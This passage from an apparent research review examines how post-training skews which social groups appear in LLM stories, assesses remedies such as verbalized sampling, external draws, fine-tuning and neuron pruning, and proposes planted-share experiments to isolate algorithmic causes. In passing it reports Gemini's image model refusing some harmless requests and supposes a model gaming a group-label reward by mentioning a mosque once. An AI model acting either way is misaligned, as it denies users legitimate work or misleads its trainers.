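Banning the most common outputs isn't enough either. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When they banned the most common names, others took their place, just as 37 had replaced 42 in GPT-4o's random numbers. Something similar may have happened in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about deaths in Odisha, where asking for "a different story" replaced nearly all the Hindu rituals with tribal or other ones.

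### When post-trained models are too varied

Post-training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. Before Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models, the models' programs were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as programs written by people, so some models' programs were more varied than people's.

They also show mathematically that supervised fine-tuning on a limited sample can make a model's output too varied or not varied enough. Suppose 95% of people give one answer and 5% another, but the model starts with a 60/40 split. If fine-tuning stops before the model has learned how lopsided the human answers are, its output will be too varied and will overrepresent the smaller group.

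Finished assistants also differ greatly from one another. In the random-choice test by Zheng and colleagues, a model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer and 1 if it chooses evenly. On the English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT-5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. The researchers didn't test the base models, so some of the differences may predate post-training.

The most direct evidence about social groups comes from Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak's test of OLMo 3, in which the first step of post-training multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. That increase could reflect either sharpening or a general shift towards women. If women were 60% of the base model's characters, sharpening with a power of 3 would multiply their odds by 2.25, almost the same increase. In occupations where the base model made most characters men, a general shift would raise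 women's share, while sharpening would usually lower it.

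## Reducing the bias without changing the training corpus

Most users of a language model can't retrain it, and even its developer may not want to pay for pretraining twice. They can still reword the prompt, change the sampling settings, train the finished model a little further or edit its internal workings. Several of these methods restore much of the variety that post-training removes. But few researchers have tested them by counting how often social groups appear in open-ended text, so most of the evidence comes from jokes, characters' names, survey answers and multiple-choice questions.

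### Asking for variety

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for variety, but this is unreliable. In a test by Seth and colleagues, asking GPT-4 Turbo for "a different story" had erratic effects on caste representation. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd character names. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name without that instruction. The chance rose in 13 of the 20 models when the instruction was added, although the average rise was small enough to be random variation.

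Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but many of the replacements were invented. In English stories, the share of names that appear in US Social Security records fell from 52% to 20%. In German stories, the share found in Berlin's register of newborns fell from 43% to 9%.

Telling a model to specify a character's gender or race doesn't solve the problem if the model still chooses which one. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the prompts behind the main scores required a gender, a race or ethnicity, a religion and a sexual orientation for every character, but left the values open. The share of each group among the six models' characters was still far from its share of the population. Asking for many stories at once, as Dimgba and colleagues did, at least lets the model balance the characters across the stories.

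Telling a model to disregard race and gender can also backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the description omitted race and gender. With no instruction to ignore race or gender, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. This gap grew to 4.64 when the prompt said to ignore them, and to 9.24 when it asked what the model would have decided without knowing them. Individual answers moved further from the blind ones even though the instructions shrank some of the average differences between groups.

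A fresh copy of the model that received only the edited description couldn't be influenced by race or gender, because neither was in its input. The experiment tested decisions about people rather than stories, but the result suggests that changing a model's input is more reliable than asking it to correct itself.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several answers, each with a probability. A user might request five wedding stories with their probabilities, and software would then draw one of the five, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The method relies on post-trained models being much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so a request for a joke produces a stock joke, but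 a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied set.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as ordinary prompting did. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After preference optimisation, the model kept 23.8% of that diversity with ordinary prompts (a score of 10.8%) and 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

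In one example, a model asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote each time about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her home. Verbalized sampling instead produced stories about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed during a dance.

Part of the benefit comes from asking for several answers together. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

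| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list did almost as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the correct ones, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Stating probabilities may therefore help with stories and poems, but it isn't always better than asking for a list.

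The result closest to representational bias concerns US states. Ordinary prompts to name a state kept producing California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the states, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public corpus used as a stand-in for its training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. That may be a good fit across 50 states, but for two groups it would be a serious error, roughly the difference between an 80/20 split and a 95/5 split.

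If the method works the same way for religion, it will tend to restore the corpus's shares. It could undo sharpening from post-training, but if 4% of the wedding passages in the corpus are about the minority, even a perfect result would be about 4%. Another version of the prompt limits the model to answers with a stated probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. This increases diversity further and would favour rare groups, but nobody has measured by how much. Zhang and colleagues didn't count social groups in their stories.

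The method adds little overhead beyond the extra text. Quality dropped somewhat in the smaller models, and it also drops when a user requests too many answers at once. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

The variety can be shallow, however. *Synonymix* (2026) used an open OpenAI model to write life stories for simulated people and found that the stories differed in their facts but shared a style. Several mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and the "kitchen floor". The paper then tried verbalized sampling, but even the stories with low stated probabilities kept similar markers.

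### Choosing the group outside the model

To avoid the model's bias in choosing a group, a developer can have ordinary software choose it. The software draws a religion from a chosen distribution, such as an 80/20 split, and adds it to the prompt, as in "Write a story about a Muslim wedding in Uttar Pradesh." The share of stories about each religion then depends only on the draw and on whether the model follows the instruction.

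*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, uses this approach to create 100 simulated users. Clinicians set the suicide risk as high for 30% of the users, medium for 30%, low for 30% and none for 10%. Within each level, software randomly assigned other traits, such as age, gender and financial stress, and GPT-5.2 then helped write the biographies.

The software drew each trait independently, which would be a mistake for correlated traits. A story generator that drew religion and caste separately could produce combinations that hardly exist. It would need each combination's share of the population, which is harder to find than the totals for each trait.

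An external draw sets how often a group appears but not how the model depicts it. *VERA-MH* left out race and withheld the users' names from the model that played them, because its designers feared that the model would act out stereotypes instead of portraying a person accurately.

Users without such software can have the model make the draw itself. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and use it to choose. The models often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after division. For example, the string "k7Qz" has the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders from 0 to 7 stand for the majority and 8 or 9 for the minority, this story is about the majority. The characters don't have to be perfectly random, because the remainders become more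 evenly distributed as the string gets longer, provided the characters are independent and none is too heavily skewed.

On an uneven choice between two options, GPT-4o's divergence from the target fell from 0.117 to 0.010. With a 70/30 target, a model that always chose the likelier option would have a divergence of 0.117, and one that missed the 70% by about 12 percentage points would have a divergence of 0.010. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came within about 5 points of the target. One of the five models did slightly worse on an even two-way choice, where it had already been close to the target. Like an external draw, the method needs someone to supply the target shares.

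Mozo Quesada and colleagues built a system that tracks which names a model has already used, which prompting alone does not do. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. Software outside the model records how often each name has appeared and favours sets whose names are still rare. The strictest version cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4% and kept the share of real names fairly close to its usual level, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens.

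A similar counter could keep the shares of social groups on target across thousands of stories, but the software would have to choose the group before the model starts writing, instead of filling in the names afterward. A wedding story already contains a particular group's customs, even with the names left blank.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

A company that adjusts its product for diversity must also decide which requests the adjustment applies to. In early 2024, Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot. According to MobileSyrup (2024), a technology news site, the generator produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of figures such as the US Founding Fathers. About three weeks after the launch, Google paused the generation of images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it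 wrong. We'll do better*, acknowledged on the company's behalf that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

In Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Google says it wanted the images to show a wide range of people, but its efforts "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google's explanation doesn't confirm the usual account, which is that its software added hidden diversity instructions to users' prompts. Extra training could have had the same effect.

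Whatever the mechanism, a target that may have been reasonable for "a doctor" was wrong for a historical scene. A system that draws groups at random must first check whether the prompt leaves the group open, and that check can also be wrong. Showing users the added words would let them correct such mistakes. In Nizam and Davis's image system, the user picks the target, so it is at least not hidden from them.

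### What temperature can restore

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but the software applies it to one token at a time, and at each step thousands of unsuitable tokens gain probability along with the suitable ones. Flattening the probabilities of whole stories could reverse sharpening. For example, if post-training has raised the probability of every story to the power of 3, raising the new probabilities to the power of 1/3 would restore the original ones.

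Suppose a suitable word has a probability of 0.999 at some point in a story, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens have 0.0000001 each, or 0.1% in total. At a temperature of 1.4, each unsuitable token's weight becomes 0.00001, and the unsuitable tokens together have about 9% of the probability. A story sampled this way would soon stop making sense.

In a comparison of 100 generated stories, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that raising the temperature to 1.4 increased diversity but made the text less fluent, with errors in individual words. Yun and colleagues found that answers to open-ended prompts remained similar even at high temperatures. No temperature that OpenAI allows would be high enough to correct an extreme preference like GPT-4o's on the 70/30 request.

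Temperature is still worth checking. Sampling below 1 makes a model's likeliest outputs even more frequent without improving representation, and returning to 1 takes no extra work. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining temperature with verbalized sampling can balance diversity and quality better than using temperature with ordinary prompts.

### Training the finished model towards a target

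Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to change the proportions in a model's output, because it uses the same logarithmic loss that trains the model to match the corpus during pretraining. A developer collects examples in the desired proportions and trains the model to imitate them. In the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the training examples were the answers of real people in that group. Fine-tuning corrected both output that was too uniform and output that was too varied.

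Beyond about 3,000 examples, the typical chance that two of a model's answers matched was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could widen the gap. On one survey, the model that started closest to the human level briefly reached 2.22 times that level before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far variety can be off. If C(P) is the chance that two answers from the target distribution match, and C(Q) is the same chance for the model, then

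|C(P) − C(Q)| ≤ √KL(P‖Q)

If the target split is 80/20 and the model's is 95/5, the divergence is 0.14, so the gap in variety can't exceed 0.37. The actual gap is about 0.23. A model that reversed the target to 20/80 would have no gap in variety, but its divergence would be 0.83. A developer should therefore check both the variety of the answers and the loss on new examples from the target, because swapping the groups would raise the loss.

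Unlike survey answers, wedding stories don't come from a short list of options, so fine-tuning on them would require many examples by people who know the customs. Much of the work would be the same as diversifying a corpus. The main advantage is less computing, since the developer wouldn't have to repeat pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can also aim at a target, at least in principle. The best solution under a KL penalty is proportional to p(y) e^(r(y)/β), where p(y) is a story's original probability, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a group has a share s of the model's stories, the target is t, and every story about the group earns a bonus of

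r = β ln(t/s)

Training would then multiply the probability of each of those stories by t/s. Moving a model from 96/4 to 80/20 would require a bonus of 1.61β for minority stories, which multiplies their share by 5, and a penalty of 0.18β for majority stories, which multiplies theirs by 0.83.

This calculation assumes that the stories otherwise receive equal rewards and that software can label the group correctly. A model might learn to get the right label by mentioning a mosque once and changing nothing else. The bonus would also have to differ between kinds of request, or it would repeat the Gemini mistake.

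Other methods reward variety without setting shares for particular groups. *Diverse Preference Learning* splits the KL penalty into a term that rewards varied output and a term that rewards staying close to the base model, and gives each its own strength. If λ is the strength of the first and β that of the second, training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − λ Σ q(y) ln q(y) + β Σ q(y) ln p(y)

and the best solution is proportional to p(y)^(β/λ) e^(r(y)/λ). When λ equals β, this is ordinary training. If raters also prefer typical text with strength α, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the power on p(y) becomes (α + β)/λ. Setting λ to α + β would make the power exactly 1 and cancel the sharpening. The price is that usefulness also counts for less, because the rewards are now divided by a larger number.

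In the comparison of 100 stories, setting λ to twice β increased diversity about as much as a temperature of 1.4 did, but damaged the text much less. The experiment measured how varied the stories were, not which groups appeared in them.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several related methods. Spectrum Tuning trains on diverse valid outputs, DivPO favours good answers that are rare, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods could help a group that the model seldom depicts, but nothing about rewarding rarity ensures that the increase stops when depictions match the group's share of the population.

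### Editing the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to remove the parts that produce a bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into more interpretable features. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, lists of occupations and had it attach a race or gender to each. They measured bias as how far its choices diverged from equal shares. As a control, they tested whether the model could still link names to the groups that commonly use them.

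They then switched off the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the model's answers in the name test. For race, this reduced the occupational bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, the bias fell by only 6.1%, and accuracy rose by 0.8%.

The averages include both a fall in racial bias for engineers and developers and a rise for janitors and carpenters. When Shan and Mueller applied the same approach to the education that occupations require, the error relative to US labour statistics grew by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Choosing features by how closely their activity tracked the labels reduced the education error by about 31% but raised racial bias by 3%.

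Pruning individual neurons is simpler, since it needs no autoencoder. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) ran pairs of prompts that differed in only one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and found the neurons whose activity changed most. They zeroed up to 40 of these neurons in three models with at most 3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, 40 neurons are 0.031% of those in the relevant layers, and the pruned versions kept an average of 99.49% of the original scores on five general tests.

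Removing neurons had an unpredictable effect on bias. The researchers used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on which a positive score means the answers lean towards a stereotype. Removing 20 neurons linked to religion from the largest model lowered its score from 6.0% to 1.5% on questions that didn't give enough information to answer. On questions that did contain the answer, the score went from 3.8% to −1.7%, so the bias changed direction. In the smallest model, removing five neurons lowered the score on the first kind of question but raised it on the second, and removing 40 raised both.

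The generated text was just as inconsistent. In one passage, the smallest model originally wrote that a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man, but after one edit it wrote that the officer threatened to search him. In another passage, the same edit made the model write that neighbours hated a family for not being white, which the original model hadn't written. Martra and colleagues explain that their method measures how strongly a neuron reacts to a group but not in which direction it pushes the output. They propose using pairs in which the biased version is known in advance, so that a developer could turn each neuron up or down.

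Some edits aim to increase variety in general. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changes a model's weights to encourage more original answers. On a task with single-word answers, each model's ten most common words made up an average of 25.5% of its output across six models, and the edit lowered this share by 10.2 percentage points. On tasks with sentence- or paragraph-length answers, it reduced repetition by only 2.4% to 6.3%. None of these three studies counted the groups represented in open-ended stories. People who use a model only through a company's website also can't apply such edits.

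### What these remedies cannot supply

Each of these methods mostly redistributes probability among things the model can already write. In the reinforcement learning formula, the bonus multiplies the probability of every minority story by the same number, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same. If the model can describe only two customs of a minority wedding, raising the group's share from 4% to 20% yields five times as many stories about the same two customs. If an accurate detail starts with a probability close to zero, any moderate bonus will leave it close to zero.

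A model pushed to vary its output may also invent details where it lacks information. GPT-4 Turbo made up castes in some of its stories, most often for Odisha. In tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Llama 3.3 seldom named its characters until it was given a list of banned names, and then it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Such inventions do little harm in a fantasy story, but in a story presented as showing a real community's funeral, they misrepresent a community that was previously left out. A count of the groups represented would still show an improvement.

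A developer can find out which problem applies by naming the group in the prompt and having knowledgeable readers check the results. If a request for stories about a Muslim wedding in Uttar Pradesh produces accurate and varied ones, the information is already in the model, and an external draw may be enough. If the stories are vague or wrong, someone has to supply the missing information. That doesn't always require a new corpus, since a prompt can include documents or the model can look things up. But on the cultural test *MSQA*, access to outside information brought only limited and uneven gains.

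### Targets, new settings and the quality of depiction

All of these remedies have a target, though it is sometimes unstated. Verbalized sampling leans towards the shares in the corpus, fine-tuning copies the shares in its examples, and Shan and Mueller aimed for equal shares of race and gender. An external draw requires someone to write the shares down, so others can object to them. Zheng and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly train systems towards a stated target but generally don't explain why that target should apply. It remains unclear whether the developer, the user or the people depicted should choose the target.

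It is also unclear whether an improvement carries over to new topics and languages. In the smallest model that Martra and colleagues edited, the neurons most sensitive to a group in English and in Spanish overlapped by only 13% to 20%, depending on the attribute. Removing five neurons linked to religion moved the model closer to neutral on English questions that didn't give enough information to answer, but further from neutral on the Spanish ones, where its answers already leaned against the stereotype. Lists of overused names also barely transfer between languages, although the counter that Mozo Quesada and colleagues built worked in all four languages they tried.

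A fix that works on one task may also leave the underlying association in place. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how strongly three small open models internally represented a user as an expert. The strength of this representation varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of the models' answers did, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the differences by race and gender were significant. Artificially weakening the representation cut one model's approval rate for job applicants from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the representation can affect decisions. A model that passes a count of wedding characters could therefore still treat the same groups unequally elsewhere.

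The least studied question is whether depicting a group more often also means depicting it better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked three readers to compare stories, and the readers showed no significant preference for or against the names their system chose. But it is much easier to judge whether a name fits a story than whether the story gets a minority's customs right. A proper test would give people from the depicted communities stories written with and without an external draw, and record the errors and stereotypes in each along with how often each group appears.

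## What would show that the cause is algorithmic

A remedy can work without revealing what caused the skew. For example, software that chooses each story's religion corrects the shares no matter what distorted them. To find the cause, researchers have to change one factor, keep the others the same, and train or sample again.

### Defining an algorithmic cause

A skew has an algorithmic cause if changing the objective, architecture, post-training method or sampler would materially change the skew when the data stays the same. It has a data cause if changing the data would materially change the skew when the method stays the same. A skew can have both causes. Nadkarni and colleagues test for data causes in the same way, and treat a larger change in behaviour as a sign of a stronger causal relationship.

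Every model has some training method, so blaming "the algorithm" in general is uninformative. A claim is useful if it includes a specific alternative, such as sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5, or supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

"The same data" has to include the instruction and preference data. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because post-training adds both new data and a new objective. The change in bias also has to exceed the ordinary difference between two runs of the same training recipe. A researcher should decide how large a change counts as material, say 5 percentage points, before seeing the results.

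### Why the blame may not divide

Suppose a developer wants a model's wedding stories to feature two religions equally, but the wedding passages in the corpus are split 60 to 40. Post-training then sharpens the split by raising each share to the fifth power and rescaling the results to total 100%. The table shows the majority religion's share of the model's stories with and without the uneven corpus, and with and without the sharpening. All the figures are invented.

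| | Corpus split 60/40 | Corpus split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| With sharpening | 88% | 50% |
| Without sharpening | 60% | 50% |

The majority's share is 38 points too high. Balancing the corpus would remove all 38 points, and removing the sharpening would remove 28. Those reductions add up to 66 points, so they can't be treated as each cause's separate contribution to the 38-point skew. A developer who would accept any split up to 60/40 could use either fix, and each side of the debate could cite the result as proof that its explanation is right.

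The overlap arises because sharpening acts on the imbalance that the corpus supplies. If k is the power,

ln(output odds) = k × ln(corpus odds)

With a balanced corpus, the logarithm on the right is zero, so sharpening has no effect however large k is. Some other distortions are easier to separate from the corpus's effect. For example, if training halved the minority's odds whatever the corpus contained, the two effects would add on the log-odds scale.

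One convention for dividing the 38-point increase between the two problems is to average each problem's effect over the order in which they appear. Starting from 50%, the corpus skew adds 10 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, for an average of 24. Sharpening adds nothing if it comes first and 28 points if it comes second, for an average of 14. The averages add up to 38 because the convention guarantees it. The four cells of the table are more useful to a developer because they show what each repair would achieve.

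### An experiment with planted shares

The most decisive experiment would train models on corpora in which each group's share was known. Researchers would invent two religions, so that no other text mentioned them, and write many wedding passages about each. They would then build corpora that were identical except that one religion appeared in 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% or 50% of those passages. After training several models on each corpus, they would ask the models for wedding stories and count how often each religion appeared.

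The design needs some precautions:

- The two sets of passages should be equally varied and equally predictable, because sharpening can favour a group with repetitive text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on contradictory correct and false answers. The share of probability that the models gave to correct answers depended on how predictable the false ones were.
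- For each unequal share, the religions should swap places in half of the runs. Otherwise, a short name or a memorable custom could pass for an effect of being the minority.
- The prompts should resemble the openings of the planted passages and leave the religion open.
- The researchers should sample the base models at a temperature of 1, with no tokens cut off. They should then post-train copies of each model on the same data by different methods.

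Choosing neutral post-training data is hard. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of larger models to lean towards opposite groups' opinions. They then had these models answer 5,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models came to differ in their opinions, although their training data contained no opinion questions. Post-training text written by another language model could therefore carry a preference that counting the groups represented in it would not detect.

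The experiment would be feasible on a small scale. With the swaps, it needs nine corpora, and five runs on each would make 45 models. Trhlik and colleagues needed 30 hours of processor time to train their BabyLM model, so training 45 models at that rate would take about 1,350 hours. But their model fills gaps in sentences, and the experiment needs one that writes stories, which might take more processor time.

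### Reading the curve

The researchers would plot each religion's share of the stories against its share of the corpus. The table gives the minority's expected share under three possible patterns.

| Share of corpus | Diagonal line | S-curve (power of 2) | Odds always halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 35% | 35% | 22.5% | 21.2% |
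| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

A diagonal line would mean that the model reproduces each group's share of the corpus, as the strict data-centred view predicts. Sharpening produces an S-curve, which runs below the diagonal for a minority, meets it at 50% and runs above it for a majority. The winner-take-all rule that Seth and colleagues conjecture is the extreme case, in which a group's share of the output jumps from 0% to 100% as its share of the corpus passes 50%.

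A skew that persists when both planted shares are 50% can't come from unequal shares. It might come from the wording of the passages, the religions' names, the post-training data or the training method. Changing the training method while keeping the data the same would show whether the method was responsible.

A study of a single corpus could easily confuse the last two patterns. At 35% they differ by only about 1 point, but at 50% they are 17 points apart. One equation covers all three:

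ln(output odds) = a + k × ln(corpus odds)

The diagonal has a = 0 and k = 1. An S-curve has k above 1, and a skew that persists at 50% has a nonzero a. If k is below 1, the output is more even than the corpus and overrepresents small groups.

An S-curve would show that the output departs from the planted shares, but the definition of an algorithmic cause also requires comparing methods. If DPO gave a k of 3 and supervised fine-tuning gave a k of 1 with the same texts and the same preferences among them, the choice of method would be a cause of the skew.

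### How many stories and models

The number of stories depends on which patterns the researchers want to tell apart. The following estimates give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

- Telling a 5% share from 2.6% takes about 530 stories.
- Detecting mild sharpening, with a power of 1.1, takes about 2,700 stories when the corpus share is 20%, because the expected share falls only to 17.9%.
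- Telling the S-curve from halved odds takes about 8,400 stories at a corpus share of 35%, but only about 70 at 50%.

These figures assume that the stories are independent and come from one model. Models also differ because of the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training text. If the output share varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four models would have a standard error of at least 1.5 points, no matter how many stories each model generated.

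### How much bias varies between runs

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) measured this variation for 923 professions. They gave models sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". In one RoBERTa run, this ratio kept changing after the model's loss had levelled off. Its standard deviation across later checkpoints ranged from 21% to 95% of its average, depending on the profession. How often a profession appeared in text explained almost none of the fluctuation.

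They also compared five BERT models trained with different seeds. The correlation between two models' ratios was about 0.60, so one model's ratios accounted for only about 36% of the variation in another's. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to the ratio a given corpus and method will produce for a particular profession.

Newer models have fairly stable overall scores. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compares ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their seed. Their overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. However, their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3% for physical appearance, but only from 56.9% to 61.3% for gender.

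The number of test items explains much of that contrast. The percentages imply 72 sentence pairs on appearance and 320 on gender, and in both categories the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 pairs. A large effect reported for one small category may therefore be due to chance in a single run.

The same study compares 25 models with 1 billion parameters that share an architecture but were trained on different corpora. The standard deviations of their overall scores were 1.8 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.1 on StereoSet, only slightly more than those across the ten seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size. But each corpus had only one run, so a gap of a point or two between corpora could easily be seed variation.

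Seeds also affect the results of post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same instruction data with three different seeds differed moderately in their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Averaging the scores over seeds gave more stable patterns. Nobody appears to have measured how much the share of each social group in open-ended stories varies between seeds, so the 3 points assumed above are a guess.

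### The closest test so far

Liu and colleagues ran a version of the planted-share experiment on opinions, using post-training data instead of a corpus. They chose American survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and used 25 rewordings of each question for training. They built 11 datasets in which the share of examples with one group's answer as the desired one ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

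The experiment used three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and five training routes. Every route began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then added DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt) or both. Earlier stages used a balanced mix of data, and only the last stage used the uneven data.

The researchers counted how often each model's most likely answer matched each group's, and compared that split with the split in the data. The table averages their results for the three models and three pairs of groups.

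| Training route | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 |
| Then DPO | 16.5 |
| Then GRPO | 8.9 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

The mix of opinions was the same for every route, so these differences are good evidence that the method affects the skew. The evidence that the models exaggerated their data is much weaker, because a faithful model could get a high amplification score. If 70% of the examples for a question gave the Democrats' answer, a model that copied the split would give that answer a probability of 0.7. Its most likely answer would then be the Democrats' every time, which would be scored as 100% agreement.

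Liu and colleagues also calculated a score from the full probabilities. With this score, amplification fell for all five routes, most for supervised fine-tuning, but remained positive. The score has a similar flaw, because it measures whether a model is closer to one group's real answers or the other's, and the two groups often answer alike. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans gave a certain answer. A model that gave it a probability of 0.7 would lie beyond the Democrats' figure and count as fully Democratic, even if it had copied a 70/30 dataset exactly.

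*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* shows how far pairwise scores can differ from actual shares. An 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct answers, but ranked the correct answer higher in 77.6% of pairwise comparisons. A planted-share experiment should therefore count sampled stories instead of the answers the model ranks highest.

Amplification may have been low on the route that ended with DPO and then GRPO partly because the models learned little. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. DPO had made the models very confident, so their answers may have varied too little for GRPO to learn much. When Liu and colleagues started from Llama models that already leaned towards one party, four of the 11 never reached equal agreement by this route, whatever the final mix. A second round of supervised fine-tuning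 could bring all 11 to equal agreement with a mix between 40/60 and 60/40. Whether balanced data corrects a skew can therefore depend on the training method.

The effect also weakened on questions that the training data hadn't covered in any wording. On these, only two of the 45 combinations of model, route and pair of groups showed amplification on average. A request for a wedding story usually differs from anything in the post-training data, so these results may be the better guide to how models handle one.

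### Changing the architecture

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, varied the architecture as well as the data. They trained 81 n-gram models, which predict each word by counting which words followed the previous few in the training text. They also trained 162 small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The training text came from Wikipedia in 2018, 2020 or 2024, with up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences added.

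The transformers had two, four or six layers and four, eight or 16 attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier ones. Neither the number of layers nor the number of heads correlated significantly with the CrowS-Pairs score. But with 27 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.38 would not have been significant.

The type of attention made a small difference. Models with sparse attention, which can ignore some earlier words completely, were on average 2.7 points from the neutral score of 50%, compared with 5.4 points for models with ordinary attention.

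Design had a much larger effect on the n-gram models' scores. With one simple method of handling unseen word sequences, the score fell from 51% for models that considered two words at a time to 26% for those that considered six. With a better method, it stayed between 49% and 50%. The data was the same, so this meets the definition of an algorithmic effect on the score. But the scoring rule counts a tie as a preference for the anti-stereotypical sentence, and the simple method can give two unseen sentences the same probability. The fall may therefore reflect ties between sentences the models couldn't distinguish rather than a preference for anti-stereotypical ones.

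This experiment can't settle the cause of bias in large models. Modern models have many more than six layers, and even the full set of 1,000 added sentences made up only 0.07% of the training text. The transformers' average scores ranged from 40% to 54%, so most of them showed little or no stereotyping for the architecture to explain. They also scored existing sentences instead of writing stories.

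Model size may also matter. In a comparison of selected settings, the added sentences raised the small transformers' average score from 43% to 52%, while the average for larger GPT-2-style models, with 12 to 14 million parameters, fell from 51% to 49%. In a separate test, Kabir and colleagues mixed 1,000 stereotyped sentences with only 1,000 neutral ones, and the score remained low. Models apparently need a lot of text to learn such patterns at all, so a planted-share experiment with too little text would produce a misleading curve.

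### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks common kinds of evidence for an algorithmic cause of skewed group shares, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Different methods give different group shares from the same planted data, over several seeds | No published test on social groups in stories |
| Different methods give different results from the same data on another measure | The effect may not carry over to group shares |
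| A model becomes more skewed after post-training | Post-training changes both the data and the method |
| The output is more skewed than matching corpus passages | The match may be poor, and the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism |
| The output is more skewed than the census, prompts don't fix it, or one closed model shows it | The corpus share is unknown |

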